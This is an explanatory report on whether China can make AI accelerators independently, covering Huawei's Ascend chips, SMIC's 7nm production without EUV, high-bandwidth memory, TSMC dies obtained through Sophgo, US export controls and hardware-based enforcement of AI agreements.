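# Huawei Ascend, SMIC and High-Bandwidth Memory: Can China Make AI Chips Independently?

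## What an AI accelerator is made of, and what independent production would mean

Ascend is a family of AI accelerators from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company. An AI accelerator is a packaged processor for training or running AI models. The best-known ones come from the American company Nvidia, and Ascend is the main Chinese alternative. Huawei designs its accelerators but has relied on other companies for much of their production. SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation), China's leading contract chipmaker, makes processor silicon for Huawei, as the Taiwanese company TSMC did before. South Korean firms made most of the specialised memory that sits beside the processor. American export controls now forbid much of that foreign trade, and Chinese companies are trying to replace what they can no longer buy openly.

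China's progress in making AI accelerators also matters outside the chip industry, because some proposed international agreements on AI would enforce their rules through functions built into the accelerators. Such an agreement would bind a country only while that country could not make enough accelerators without those functions, and China is the main country trying to make its own.

### The parts and who makes them

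Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, points out that people use the word "chip" loosely. It can mean a single piece of silicon, called a die, or the whole device that a customer installs, called a unit. A factory makes dies by printing the same circuit many times on a round silicon wafer and then cutting the wafer up. The usual measure of a factory's capacity is wafer starts per month, the number of wafers it begins to process each month. A unit joins dies and memory in one package. Recent Ascend accelerators contain two compute dies each, so a million good compute dies make at most half a million units.

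The compute die does the arithmetic. Chipmakers can print a single die of at most about 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more area put several side by side. Nvidia's Blackwell generation uses two dies at that limit, with 208 billion transistors in total, working as one processor (Nvidia, 2024). Huawei's Ascend 910C, its most capable accelerator of 2025, also has two compute dies, of roughly 665 square millimetres each.

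High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, holds the data that the compute dies work on. Manufacturers make it by bonding memory dies on top of one another into a stack. Stacking puts a lot of memory within a few millimetres of the processor and allows a very wide connection to it. A large model does not fit on the compute die, so the accelerator has to read the model's parameters from memory over and over to generate text. If the memory is slow, the arithmetic circuits sit idle. Two versions of Huawei's Ascend 950 share the same compute die, but one moves 4 terabytes of data a second and the other 1.6. Epoch AI believes the slower version uses cheaper, non-stacked memory, and Huawei aims it at the part of the work that needs less memory traffic.

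Compute dies and memory stacks sit together on an interposer, usually a slice of silicon that carries thousands of short copper connections but does no computing. The package is the outer structure that holds all of this and connects it to the circuit board. Assembling it, called packaging, is a separate manufacturing step that requires its own machines and can introduce its own defects.

Nvidia owns none of the factories involved. The annual report that accompanies Nvidia's *Proxy Statement for the 2026 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2026) lists TSMC and Samsung as makers of its wafers, and SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung as suppliers of its memory. Huawei's suppliers have to be inferred. The best evidence comes from teardowns, in which analysts open a chip and examine it under microscopes to find out who made its parts and by which process. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance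 Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) reports a teardown of an accelerator taken from a working server design. TechInsights, a Canadian firm, also opened several 910Cs, and Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) gives the results.

| Part | Nvidia B200 | Huawei Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia (United States) | Huawei (China) |
| Compute dies | Two, from TSMC (Taiwan) | Two, from TSMC in the samples opened; SMIC (China) also makes Ascend dies |
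| Memory | Eight stacks of HBM3E from SK Hynix (South Korea) | Older HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix (South Korea) |
| Interposer and packaging | TSMC, with small silicon bridges in place of one large interposer | Packaging partners that Epoch AI does not name |

A few opened samples cannot show what share of all 910Cs had Taiwanese dies. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, a study from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) estimate that the vast majority did. They also report that every 910B and 910C obtained by the US government, TechInsights and others contained TSMC dies. Earlier accounts named SMIC as the manufacturer of the 910B. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* repeated that attribution and compared photographs of the 910B and the older 910, finding that the 910B had fewer processing cores and a different layout. The new layout shows that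 Huawei redesigned the die, but it is weak evidence of which company manufactured it.

### Foundries, nodes, light and yield

A foundry is a company that makes chips designed by other companies, working from their finished layouts. TSMC is the largest in the world, and SMIC is the largest in China.

A process node is a generation of chipmaking technology. Names such as "7nm" and "5nm" once referred to a length on the chip, but they are now labels, and a smaller number is only meant to indicate more transistors in the same area. SMIC's second and third 7nm-class processes are called N+2 and N+3. *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* (James, 2026) describes a teardown of a Huawei phone processor which found that N+3's finest wires are 32.5 nanometres apart. That is closer together than on 18A, a process from the American chipmaker Intel, even though the name 18A suggests something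 several times finer. Yet N+3 fits 38% fewer transistors than 18A into the same area. Transistor density is a better basis for comparing processes. Epoch AI puts N+3 at about 113 million transistors per square millimetre and TSMC's N3P, the process for Nvidia's Rubin generation, at about 224 million.

Lithography projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer with light, and the wavelength limits how fine a pattern one exposure can draw. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light of 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and China cannot buy them. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres for their finest patterns. Chinese factories have many DUV machines and draw finer patterns with them by multi-patterning, which prints one layer through several rounds of exposure, deposition or etching. The extra rounds take time and add chances for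 error. TrendForce (2025), citing the Taiwanese newspaper *Commercial Times*, expected them to lower both yield and efficiency on SMIC's N+3 process.

Yield is the share of dies, stacks or packages that work. For dies it depends heavily on size, because a single defect in the wrong place can ruin a die and a bigger die offers a bigger target. The simplest model scatters defects at random over the wafer. If a die has area *A* and the wafer has *D* defects per unit of area, the share of good dies is

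*Y* = e^(−*AD*)

At an illustrative defect density of 0.2 per square centimetre, which is not an estimate of SMIC's, a die of 665 square millimetres yields about 26% and one of 400 about 45%. More of the smaller dies fit on a wafer and a larger share of them work, so each wafer gives about 2.8 times as many good dies and about 1.7 times as much working silicon. Huawei made this reduction in die size between the 910C and the 950, and Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason, because the 950 depends much more on SMIC. Packaging has its own yield, and a failed package can waste the good dies and memory inside it.

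Because accelerators differ in speed, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak arithmetic speed by that of one Nvidia H100, which first shipped in 2022. By Epoch AI's figures, the better version of the Ascend 950 equals about half an H100. The measure makes it easy to add up different chips, but it leaves out memory and software. Epoch AI expects Ascend chips to do worse in practice than their peak speed suggests.

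### What an enforcement feature is

An enforcement feature is a function in a chip that lets an outside party verify, license or limit its use. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, describes a simple one called offline licensing. The chip needs an active licence to run, and each licence covers a set amount of work. A meter inside the chip counts the operations it performs, and when the count reaches the limit, the chip slows down or turns off until its owner obtains a new licence. If an international body issued the licences, it could withhold them from a government that broke an agreement, and that government's accelerators would slow down or stop without anyone entering its data centres.

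Features of this kind are part of the chip's design. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal to scatter thousands of small security circuits across the compute die. Each would check the licence and control some logic that the chip cannot run without. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100, but the chip's designer would have to choose to include them, or its government would have to require it. CNAS looks to the American companies Nvidia, Intel and AMD to develop such features.

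The agreement therefore depends on who else can make accelerators. A country that buys all its accelerators from companies that include the feature would lose the use of them if it broke the agreement, and would have no other supplier. A country with its own supply could let the licences lapse and carry on with unlicensed chips. How much this matters depends on quantity, since a few thousand unlicensed accelerators would not replace a few million licensed ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats the present concentration of chipmaking in a few companies as a shrinking opportunity. By the estimates that Ansari collects, developing the metering circuits would take 18 months to four years, and spreading them widely enough would take another four. A programme that began in 2026 would therefore not take full effect until the early 2030s, so the growth of Chinese chip production matters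 as much as its present size.

### Foreign parts and foreign control

An accelerator can contain foreign parts without containing a foreign enforcement feature. When TSMC manufactured dies for the 910C, it reproduced Huawei's layout, and Huawei had no reason to include a licensing circuit that others would control. Nobody outside China can license those accelerators or switch them off. An agreement that relies on hardware features would therefore be no more able to control a finished 910C with a Taiwanese die and Korean memory than one made entirely in China.

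Foreign parts matter because their supply can stop. TSMC can refuse new orders, and South Korea can block memory shipments. A government might also let TSMC serve Chinese customers only if their designs included an enforcement feature, but that demand would still depend on the threat to withhold dies. The threat doesn't affect accelerators already in use, and stockpiles weaken it further. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) describes how Huawei kept up its output with a die bank, a store of finished TSMC-made dies waiting for packaging.

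An Nvidia accelerator with a licensing circuit would be the reverse case. It would remain under outside control even after smugglers took it into China, unless someone there disabled the circuit. CNAS notes that today's commercial versions of such mechanisms are not typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware.

### Three levels of independence

Independent production means production that foreigners cannot stop. It has three levels: Chinese design, Chinese-made parts, and Chinese-made machines and materials. An accelerator can pass at one level and fail at the next, as the 910C does. Patel, Nishball and Xie say it was designed entirely in China, but they list wafers from TSMC, memory from Samsung and factory equipment from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan.

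Chinese design is the level that keeps foreign enforcement features out, and Huawei has reached it. Design alone produces no chips, however.

An accelerator has Chinese-made parts if Chinese factories make its compute dies and HBM and also package them. The scarcest part limits output, because a compute die is useless without memory. Huawei-branded memory may be designed in China but made abroad, as the 910C's compute dies were. Huawei was shipping its own HBM by late November 2026, but *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that Huawei named no source for it and that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume. Earlier that month, *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report that Huawei had told some customers to find their own memory, along with an account of smuggling through Hong Kong.

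The most demanding level of independence is making chips with Chinese machines and materials. SMIC makes dies in China and CXMT, China's largest memory maker, makes memory there, but both largely use imported equipment. They also import chemicals such as photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the pattern in lithography. Cutting off these supplies would work more slowly than cutting off finished dies. A factory that can't buy new machines can still run the ones it has, and mainly loses the ability to expand. Without foreign spare parts and servicing, its output would probably decline over time. But a factory uses up photoresist every day, so without imports it could run only until its stock ran out, unless a Chinese substitute worked well enough. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese-made advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

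Huawei already controls the design, so outsiders can now influence only how many accelerators it can build. That leaves four factual questions. Can China make the compute die without EUV and at a tolerable yield? Can it make the memory? How many finished accelerators can it build from the two? How much of that output would continue if foreign dies, memory, machines and materials stopped arriving?

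## 2019 to 2023: Huawei loses TSMC, and SMIC makes 7nm chips without EUV

Huawei launched its first data-centre accelerator, the Ascend 910, in August 2019. Huawei (2019) rated it at 256 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training AI models, and called it the most powerful AI processor in the world. HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design subsidiary, designed the chip and its 32 processing cores in China, and TSMC made the compute die in Taiwan on a process called N7+. *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) describes N7+ as TSMC's first process to use EUV, and Huawei as the process's only customer.

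TechInsights put the 910's peak speed within 20% of that of Nvidia's A100, which came out a year after the 910. On a standard test of training an image-recognition model, with 512 chips of each kind, the 910 reached about 90% of the A100's score. Huawei's AI accelerators were close to the best available in 2020, but no company in China could manufacture them.

### The cut-off from TSMC

The United States put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019, which meant that American suppliers needed a government licence to sell to it. The listing did little to stop TSMC from supplying Huawei, because chips made in Taiwan mostly fell outside American export law. *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Huawei replaced American chips with its own. Huawei designed these chips with American software and had them made in foreign factories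 full of American machines.

In May 2020 the Commerce Department expanded the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to some goods made abroad with American technology, to cover chips HiSilicon had designed. *TSMC Confirms Halt to Huawei Shipments In September* (Frumusanu, 2020) reported that TSMC had accepted no new orders from Huawei after May 15. Chips already in production could still ship until September 14, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2020), and Huawei used those months to stockpile chips.

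Huawei could still buy chips designed by other companies until August 2020, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) extended the rule to any sale to which Huawei was a party, whoever had designed the chip. TSMC's *2020 Annual Report* states that the company had shipped nothing to Huawei since September 15, 2020. Fortune (2020) reported that Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, had already told an industry audience that production of the company's high-end Kirin phone processors would end that day.

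Huawei's revenue fell 28.5% between 2020 and 2021. TechInsights concluded at the time that Huawei could not achieve its AI ambitions until it resolved the sanctions. That conclusion depended on no Chinese foundry being able to replace TSMC.

### SMIC loses EUV but keeps buying other machines

SMIC had ordered an EUV machine from ASML, but ASML's licence to export it expired on June 30, 2019, and the Dutch government did not renew it. The United States could not legally block the sale itself. American law covered foreign machines sold to China only if American parts made up more than 25% of their value, and an audit found that the EUV machine fell below that threshold, according to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*. The Trump administration therefore lobbied the Dutch, and CSIS dates an informal agreement between the two governments to early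 2020.

SMIC's joint chief executive, Liang Mong Song, said that the company's first two processes after 14nm, N+1 and N+2, would not use EUV, and that only later ones would switch to it, once the equipment was ready (CnTechPost, 2020). He had told investors in February 2020 that N+1 used 57% less power than SMIC's 14nm process and reduced the area of logic circuits by 63%. But it improved performance by only 20%, compared with about 35% for other companies' 7nm processes.

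In December 2020 the Commerce Department added SMIC to the Entity List, which already included Huawei. The department would by default refuse licences for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10nm or below, and would judge other items case by case. A department official told reporters that SMIC did not yet have the technology for those nodes and that "they certainly would need a U.S. tool" to reach production, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020). SMIC said the listing would hurt its development of 10nm and smaller processes.

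The rule did not keep American machines out of SMIC, though the official was probably right that SMIC needed them. Very few machines are uniquely required for 7nm. Industry sources told CSIS that factories can sometimes reuse more than 90% of their 14nm equipment at 10nm and below, so a supplier could truthfully say in its licence application that a machine had other uses. Between November 2020 and April 2021 the department approved licences worth nearly $42 billion for sales to SMIC. It began refusing most applications for SMIC's most advanced factories only after August 2021. The listing firmly blocked little except EUV machines, which the Dutch were already withholding.

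### How to print lines finer than the light allows

Engineers describe how tightly lines are packed by their pitch, the distance from the centre of one line to the centre of the next. Half the pitch is about the width of one line. The smallest half-pitch that a single exposure can print is

half-pitch = *k*₁ × *λ* / *NA*

Here *λ* is the wavelength of the light. *NA*, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can handle. The best DUV machines hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35 and gives the method its name, immersion lithography. The factor *k*₁ covers everything else, such as the photoresist and the angle of the illumination. For evenly spaced lines it cannot go below 0.25, and 0.28 is already demanding in mass production. For immersion machines with 193nm light this gives

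0.28 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 40 nanometres

The lines are therefore at least 80 nanometres apart. An EUV machine has a smaller numerical aperture, 0.33, but its light has a much shorter wavelength, 13.5nm. Even with an easier *k*₁ of 0.4, it can print lines about 33 nanometres apart in one exposure.

A 7nm-class chip needs lines less than 80 nanometres apart. Ahmad and Wagner's comparison of SMIC's processes implies that the finest wires on N+2 have a pitch of about 40 nanometres. The transistors are built on fins, thin upright ridges of silicon that can be even closer together. Ahmad and Wagner measured a fin pitch of 34 nanometres on N6, a later TSMC process of the same class.

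Self-aligned double patterning gets from 80 nanometres to 40 by using the edges of the printed lines:

1. The factory prints lines 80 nanometres apart, trims them to a width of about 20 and etches them into a temporary layer. The ridges that remain are called mandrels.
2. It coats the whole surface with an even film, 20 nanometres thick.
3. It etches straight down. This strips the film from the tops of the mandrels and from the floor between them, but leaves it standing against their sides. These upright strips are called spacers.
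4. It removes the mandrels with a chemical that doesn't attack the spacers. Every mandrel had two sides, so two lines now stand where the factory printed one, and they are 40 nanometres apart.
5. It exposes the wafer again through another mask, to cut the lines wherever the circuit needs a gap, and etches the finished pattern into the layer below.

Quadruple patterning repeats steps 2 to 4 before making the cuts, using thinner films and the first spacers as the new mandrels. This halves the pitch again, to 20 nanometres. *Self-aligned quadruple patterning to meet requirements for fins with high density* describes a laboratory version that began with lines 90 nanometres apart. Both sets of spacers were silicon dioxide. An oxygen plasma removed the first mandrels, and a chlorine-based plasma removed the second. The finished silicon fins were 7 nanometres wide at the top.

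The method is called self-aligned because the thickness of the film, rather than a second exposure, determines the position of the new lines. But small errors in the width of the mandrels shift those lines. If the mandrels come out 22 nanometres wide instead of 20, removing them leaves gaps of 22 nanometres, and the gaps on the other side of each spacer shrink to 18. Wide and narrow gaps then alternate across the chip, a fault called pitch walking. A second round of spacers adds more error. The laboratory process kept the average error to half a nanometre, though its line edges remained wavier than the researchers wanted.

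The cuts still need ordinary alignment. At a pitch of 20 nanometres, a cut aimed at one line has about 5 nanometres to spare on each side before it damages a neighbour. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* gives an alignment accuracy of 1.6 nanometres for the DUV model that ASML is still allowed to sell to China. That error alone uses up about a third of the margin.

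Double patterning adds at least one deposition, two etches and an exposure to each layer that needs it. Quadruple patterning adds another deposition and two more etches, and usually more cuts. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, points out that quadruple patterning can reach a pitch fine enough even for 3nm chips, and that the number of cut masks makes it so costly. The extra steps also slow the factory down, and small losses at each one add up. If 60 extra steps each ruined one die in 200, together they would ruin 26% of the dies.

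TSMC had already put its first 7nm process into mass production by 2018 without EUV, and Huawei was one of the first customers for it. Nobody outside SMIC knew whether SMIC could also make 7nm chips without EUV.

### A bitcoin chip and a phone

Specialists disagreed about how widely SMIC's 7nm chip had been expected. SMIC had announced its N+1 process in early 2020 and scheduled trial production for the end of that year, but Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights wrote that many people, himself included, had not believed it was commercially feasible (*SEMICON West. SMIC’s 7nm Chips. EUV changing Fab Economics*). Clarke wrote in *Misplaced outrage over near-7nm SMIC chip* that informed people in the industry had fully expected the chip, because they had long known that customers were finishing designs for the process.

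In 2022 TechInsights bought a bitcoin-mining machine made by MinerVa, opened its processor and found proof that SMIC had made a chip with 7nm-class features. SemiAnalysis' *China's SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs* reports that the chip measured only 19.3 square millimetres and that MinerVa said it had been in production since July 2021. A mining chip is a relatively easy first product for a new process because it lacks the dense blocks of on-chip memory that a phone processor needs, which are hard to manufacture.

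It was debatable whether N+1 was a 7nm process. Jones found that its fins were further apart than in TSMC's 10nm process, while its gates and a key layer of wiring had the same spacing. But SMIC arranged the basic circuit blocks more compactly and reached 89 million transistors per square millimetre, close to the first 7nm processes of TSMC and Samsung, so Jones accepted N+1 as a 7nm-class process. TechInsights' early images had suggested that it was a close copy of TSMC's 7nm process. Jones thought SMIC might have adopted elements of that process but saw many differences, including some layout features more advanced than TSMC's.

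Huawei supplied stronger evidence on August 29, 2023, when it began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a new processor called the Kirin 9000S. TechInsights measured the die at 107 square millimetres, 2% larger than the Kirin 9000, which TSMC had made for Huawei on its 5nm process. Features on the die indicated that SMIC had made it. The gates, fins and lowest wires were closer together than on SMIC's 14nm process but farther apart than on 5nm processes, and TechInsights concluded that SMIC had used its N+2 process. Yole Group, another teardown firm, confirmed that the process differed from the Kirin 9000's but only assumed that it was N+2.

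The Kirin 9000S was a complete phone processor with a built-in 5G modem and on-chip memory, so SMIC had moved well beyond mining chips. In October 2022, the US had further restricted advanced chipmaking equipment, spare parts and servicing for all of China, but SMIC had already been working on N+2 since at least early 2020.

### What a teardown leaves out

In *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, a set of answers TechInsights published after the mining-chip discovery, Abt says that a teardown reveals structures, materials and dimensions but cannot identify the machines that made them. Ahmad and Wagner accept the same limit. They can distinguish double from quadruple patterning in their cross-sections, but they cannot determine the wavelength of the light used. The claim that SMIC worked without EUV is therefore a safe inference from China's inability to buy the machines, but microscopy has not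 confirmed it.

Analysts also can't measure yield from the chips they buy, because the failed ones never leave the factory. Teardown firms publish costs, but they calculate them from models that assume a yield. Analysts also can't tell from one chip how many others were made. Abt expected SMIC's 7nm output to be very limited, but that was a guess based on the difficulty of the process. Huawei's sales plans were better evidence of volume, and CSIS put them at roughly 40 million phones in 2023, about half of them with the new processor.

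The yield of small chips is also a poor guide to the yield of AI accelerators, whose larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. At the illustrative density of 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 96% of the mining chips and 81% of the Kirins would work, but only about a quarter of dies as large as the 910B's. At five times that density, 82% of the mining chips and 34% of the Kirins would still work, but fewer than one in 700 of the accelerator dies. A factory could therefore have supplied both smaller chips while making almost no working accelerators. Designers can save some defective dies by including spare cores and switching off the faulty ones.

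The teardowns also showed little about how much the chips depended on foreign technology, beyond the fact that they were made in a Chinese factory. Industry experts told CSIS that China's equipment makers together could not supply even 10% of the types of machine that a 7nm factory needs. SMIC had also received substantial technical advice from foreigners. CSIS thought Huawei had most likely used pirated American design software, because it had announced its own tools for 14nm only in March 2023, too late for a 7nm phone chip that went on sale in August. Ahmad and Wagner instead take the Kirin 9000S as a sign that Huawei already had working Chinese design tools. CSIS's argument from timing seems stronger for 2023, though Huawei could keep using pirated software without its maker's approval.

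### From the Ascend 910 to the 910B

The 910's successor, the 910B, first appeared in Huawei's technical documents in October 2022. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared the two chips on the understanding that SMIC made the 910B on its N+2 process. The die sizes below come from photographs that Tom's Hardware published.

| | Ascend 910 (2019) | Ascend 910B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
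| Compute die | 456 mm² | 666 mm² |
| Active cores | 30 to 32 | 20 to 25 |
| Peak 16-bit speed, fastest version | 320 trillion operations a second | 400 trillion |
| Main on-chip memory | 32 MB | 192 MB |
| HBM, largest version | 32 GB at 1.2 TB/s | 64 GB at 1.6 TB/s |

The 910B has a higher rated speed than the 910 despite having fewer cores. CSET attributes half of the gain to a higher clock speed and a quarter to an extra calculating unit in each core. The remaining quarter comes from Huawei counting operations that it had left out of the 910's rating. Counted the same way, the 910 would reach 340 trillion operations per second, so the 910B's peak speed is about 18% higher. Over roughly the same period, Nvidia tripled the speed of its best accelerator, from the A100 to the H100.

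CSET offers two explanations for the missing cores. Huawei may have kept all 32 on the die and disabled those that SMIC's process had left defective, or it may have designed a smaller die to fit more on each wafer. The photographs don't fit either explanation very well, because they show 25 cores on a die 46% larger than the old one. Some of the extra area holds an additional 160 MB of on-chip memory. At the density of memory blocks on a later N+2 phone chip, that memory would take up about 61 square millimetres, less than a third of the increase. Tom's Hardware thought the most likely reason for the rest was a less dense manufacturing process. Defects could still explain why Huawei sold versions with 20 to 25 working cores.

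All these explanations assume that SMIC made the 910B's die, a claim CSET took from press reports. The 910Bs that investigators opened contained TSMC dies, so the Kirin 9000S is firmer evidence of what SMIC could manufacture in 2023. Its die is about a sixth the size of the 910B's.

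## 2023 to 2024: Huawei obtains TSMC-made dies through an intermediary

Until October 2024, most analysts and reporters thought SMIC made the Ascend 910B, and the Kirin 9000S had made that more plausible. Then TechInsights opened a 910B and found a die made by TSMC. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) reported the finding on October 22, citing people who knew of the then-unpublished teardown report and said TechInsights had opened at least one accelerator.

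Early accounts did not make clear which die TSMC had made. A source quoted in The Japan Times (2024) said only that TSMC's chip was one of several in the product, so it could have been a minor component. heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators* reported that it was the compute die, and that TechInsights had traced it to N7 HPC, a version of TSMC's 7nm process for chips with high clock speeds. The packaging resembled TSMC's, but the analysts suspected it was a Chinese copy, so a Chinese company had probably assembled the accelerator with the TSMC die.

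Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* raised the possibility that TSMC had made and shipped the dies legally, before the 2020 cut-off. The dies were not leftovers from the original Ascend 910, whose die was about a third smaller and was made on a different TSMC process, N7+. That doesn't rule out old stock, because a teardown can't easily date a die and TSMC already had a 7nm process without EUV before 2020. The evidence against old stock is a recent order in TSMC's records.

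### Sophgo's order

TechInsights told TSMC what it had found before publishing, and TSMC then notified the US Commerce Department, according to the source in The Japan Times. DIGITIMES Asia's *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns* instead reports that TSMC went to the authorities promptly after receiving a suspicious order for a chip similar to the 910B. The accounts differ on whether TSMC or an outside laboratory caught the problem. By then, according to later estimates, TSMC had made millions of the dies.

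The order reportedly came from Sophgo, a Chinese company that designs AI chips for specialised jobs such as video analysis. Sophgo has ties to Bitmain, a large maker of bitcoin-mining machines, and a Bitmain founder reportedly co-founded it. *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* (Shilov) reports that TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo after the teardown. *TSMC could face US$1 billion or more fine from US probe* (Freifeld, 2025) cites two people familiar with the American investigation who said the chip TSMC made for Sophgo matched the one in the 910B.

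Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei and said it had sent TSMC a detailed report to prove that it was not involved. Huawei said that it complied with American rules and had never presented a 910B, although unofficial accounts relayed by heise online said that Baidu and other large Chinese cloud companies had received the chip from 2022. TSMC repeated that it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. That can be narrowly true even if all the reports about Sophgo are correct, because TSMC would have been selling to Sophgo.

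Sophgo's denial is harder to reconcile with the rest. An accelerator's compute die is a custom layout with billions of transistors, so two companies would not produce the same one by chance. If Sophgo's order did match Huawei's design, somebody either passed the design to Sophgo or ordered in Sophgo's name. However, the claim that they matched comes from unnamed sources, and no court has tested it. The best official support is that the Commerce Department put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, an unnamed Taiwanese official had also acknowledged to the *New York Times* that the chips "ended up in the hands of Huawei".

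Microscopy showed that TSMC made the die and which process it used. Accounts of who ordered the dies, when, and how many reached Huawei rely on testimony and estimates.

### The size of the die bank

Government officials told CSIS in early 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, put the number at nearly 3 million in April, and Patel and colleagues put it at more than 2.9 million in September. These two higher figures are so close that they may come from the same source, so they shouldn't count as independent estimates. The officials' figure is a minimum, so it does not contradict them.

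SemiAnalysis also estimated that the wafers cost roughly $500 million, or about $170 for each of the 2.9 million dies. John Moolenaar (2026), who chairs the House Select Committee on China, cited the $500 million figure in a letter to the Commerce Department. The letter dates the deliveries to 2023 and 2024. CSIS estimates that a wafer holds roughly 80 dies of this size, so TSMC must have processed at least 36,000 wafers, and more if some dies were defective.

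Huawei could package the dies as it obtained memory, and it had also stockpiled foreign HBM. The 910B uses one of these dies and the 910C uses two. Industry sources told CSIS that only about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging, so 2 million dies would make about 750,000 working 910Cs.

### The Ascend 910C

The 2024 discovery concerned the 910B, and some writers still believed that SMIC made the dies for its successor, the 910C. In March 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* accepted that an intermediary had obtained dies from TSMC but said they were the old 910 design from 2019. According to the article, SMIC made both the 910B and the 910C, and TSMC had no part in either.

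TechInsights obtained the 910C in 2025 and had released its first analyses to subscribers by August 25, according to its own notice (TechInsights, 2025). The results became widely known in October, when Bloomberg Law reported that the chip contained TSMC dies and older South Korean memory (HBM2E). TSMC replied, in a statement quoted by Notebookcheck, that the die was the one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not a more recent or more advanced one. This reply weakens the Tom's Hardware account because it implies that the 910B and 910C contain the same die. It also suggests that Huawei was drawing on a stockpile, though TSMC had an obvious interest in saying that the die was not new.

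Bloomberg Law reported that Huawei had used the foreign parts in "at least some" of its 910Cs. Moolenaar went further in a December letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025), writing that the available evidence suggested the 910C "was not made in China, but in Taiwan and South Korea". He doubted that China could produce it at scale, or at all.

The samples can't support so broad a claim. Even if only 55% of 910Cs contained TSMC dies, five chosen at random would all contain them about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). TechInsights, a Canadian firm, also didn't have a random sample, only the units it could get by the summer of 2025. If Huawei used its TSMC dies first, early units would contain more of them than later ones. The teardown shows that the 910C did not depend on SMIC, but it can't show how many SMIC dies went into other units.

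### The threatened penalty

Besides the ban on supplying Huawei, American export law bars TSMC from making certain advanced chips for any Chinese customer without a licence. TSMC could therefore have broken the law even if it did not know Huawei was involved. Heim told Freifeld that the design was clearly for AI and that TSMC should not have made it for a company headquartered in China.

In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping to China any chips of 7nm or below that could be used for AI. In April 2025 two people familiar with the investigation told Freifeld that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the case. The rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, which would be $1 billion based on SemiAnalysis's figure of $500 million. For comparison, the hard-disk maker Seagate paid $300 million in 2023, about 27% of the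 value of the $1.1 billion of drives it had shipped to Huawei.

Moolenaar still described TSMC's penalty for the affair as potential in August 2026, so Notebookcheck's coverage of the 910C appears to be wrong in saying that TSMC had already paid a $1 billion fine.

### The foundry due-diligence rule

In January 2025 the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued a rule to prevent a repeat, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. The Foundry Due Diligence Rule, as it is usually called, applies to foundries and to companies that package and test chips for others, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* explains.

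Before the rule, a customer could misstate a chip's specifications or its final user, and the foundry might believe the claim. Now the foundry must presume that any advanced logic chip made at the 16nm or 14nm node or below is a restricted AI chip that needs an export licence. It can overcome the presumption in several ways, which depend partly on whether the American government has approved the company that designed the chip. CSIS expected the rule to make it very difficult, and probably impossible, for Chinese AI firms to get restricted chips from TSMC, even through shell companies.

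It soon became unclear whether the foundry rule still had any force. The rule sets out which chips foundries must treat as restricted, but the worldwide licence requirement for those chips came from a separate regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had published a day earlier. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that this had left the foundry rule without the licence requirement it depended on. In June, Senators Jim Banks and Andy Kim had urged the administration to stop foundries from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries, according to Nellis in *US lawmakers urge tighter rules on contract chipmakers*.

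Moolenaar's August letter was milder. He called the problem an ambiguity and wrote that, as far as his committee knew, TSMC and other foundries had followed the rule throughout. If he is right, the gap in the rule's text did not change what the foundries did. Neither he nor Warren cited a second confirmed case like Sophgo's.

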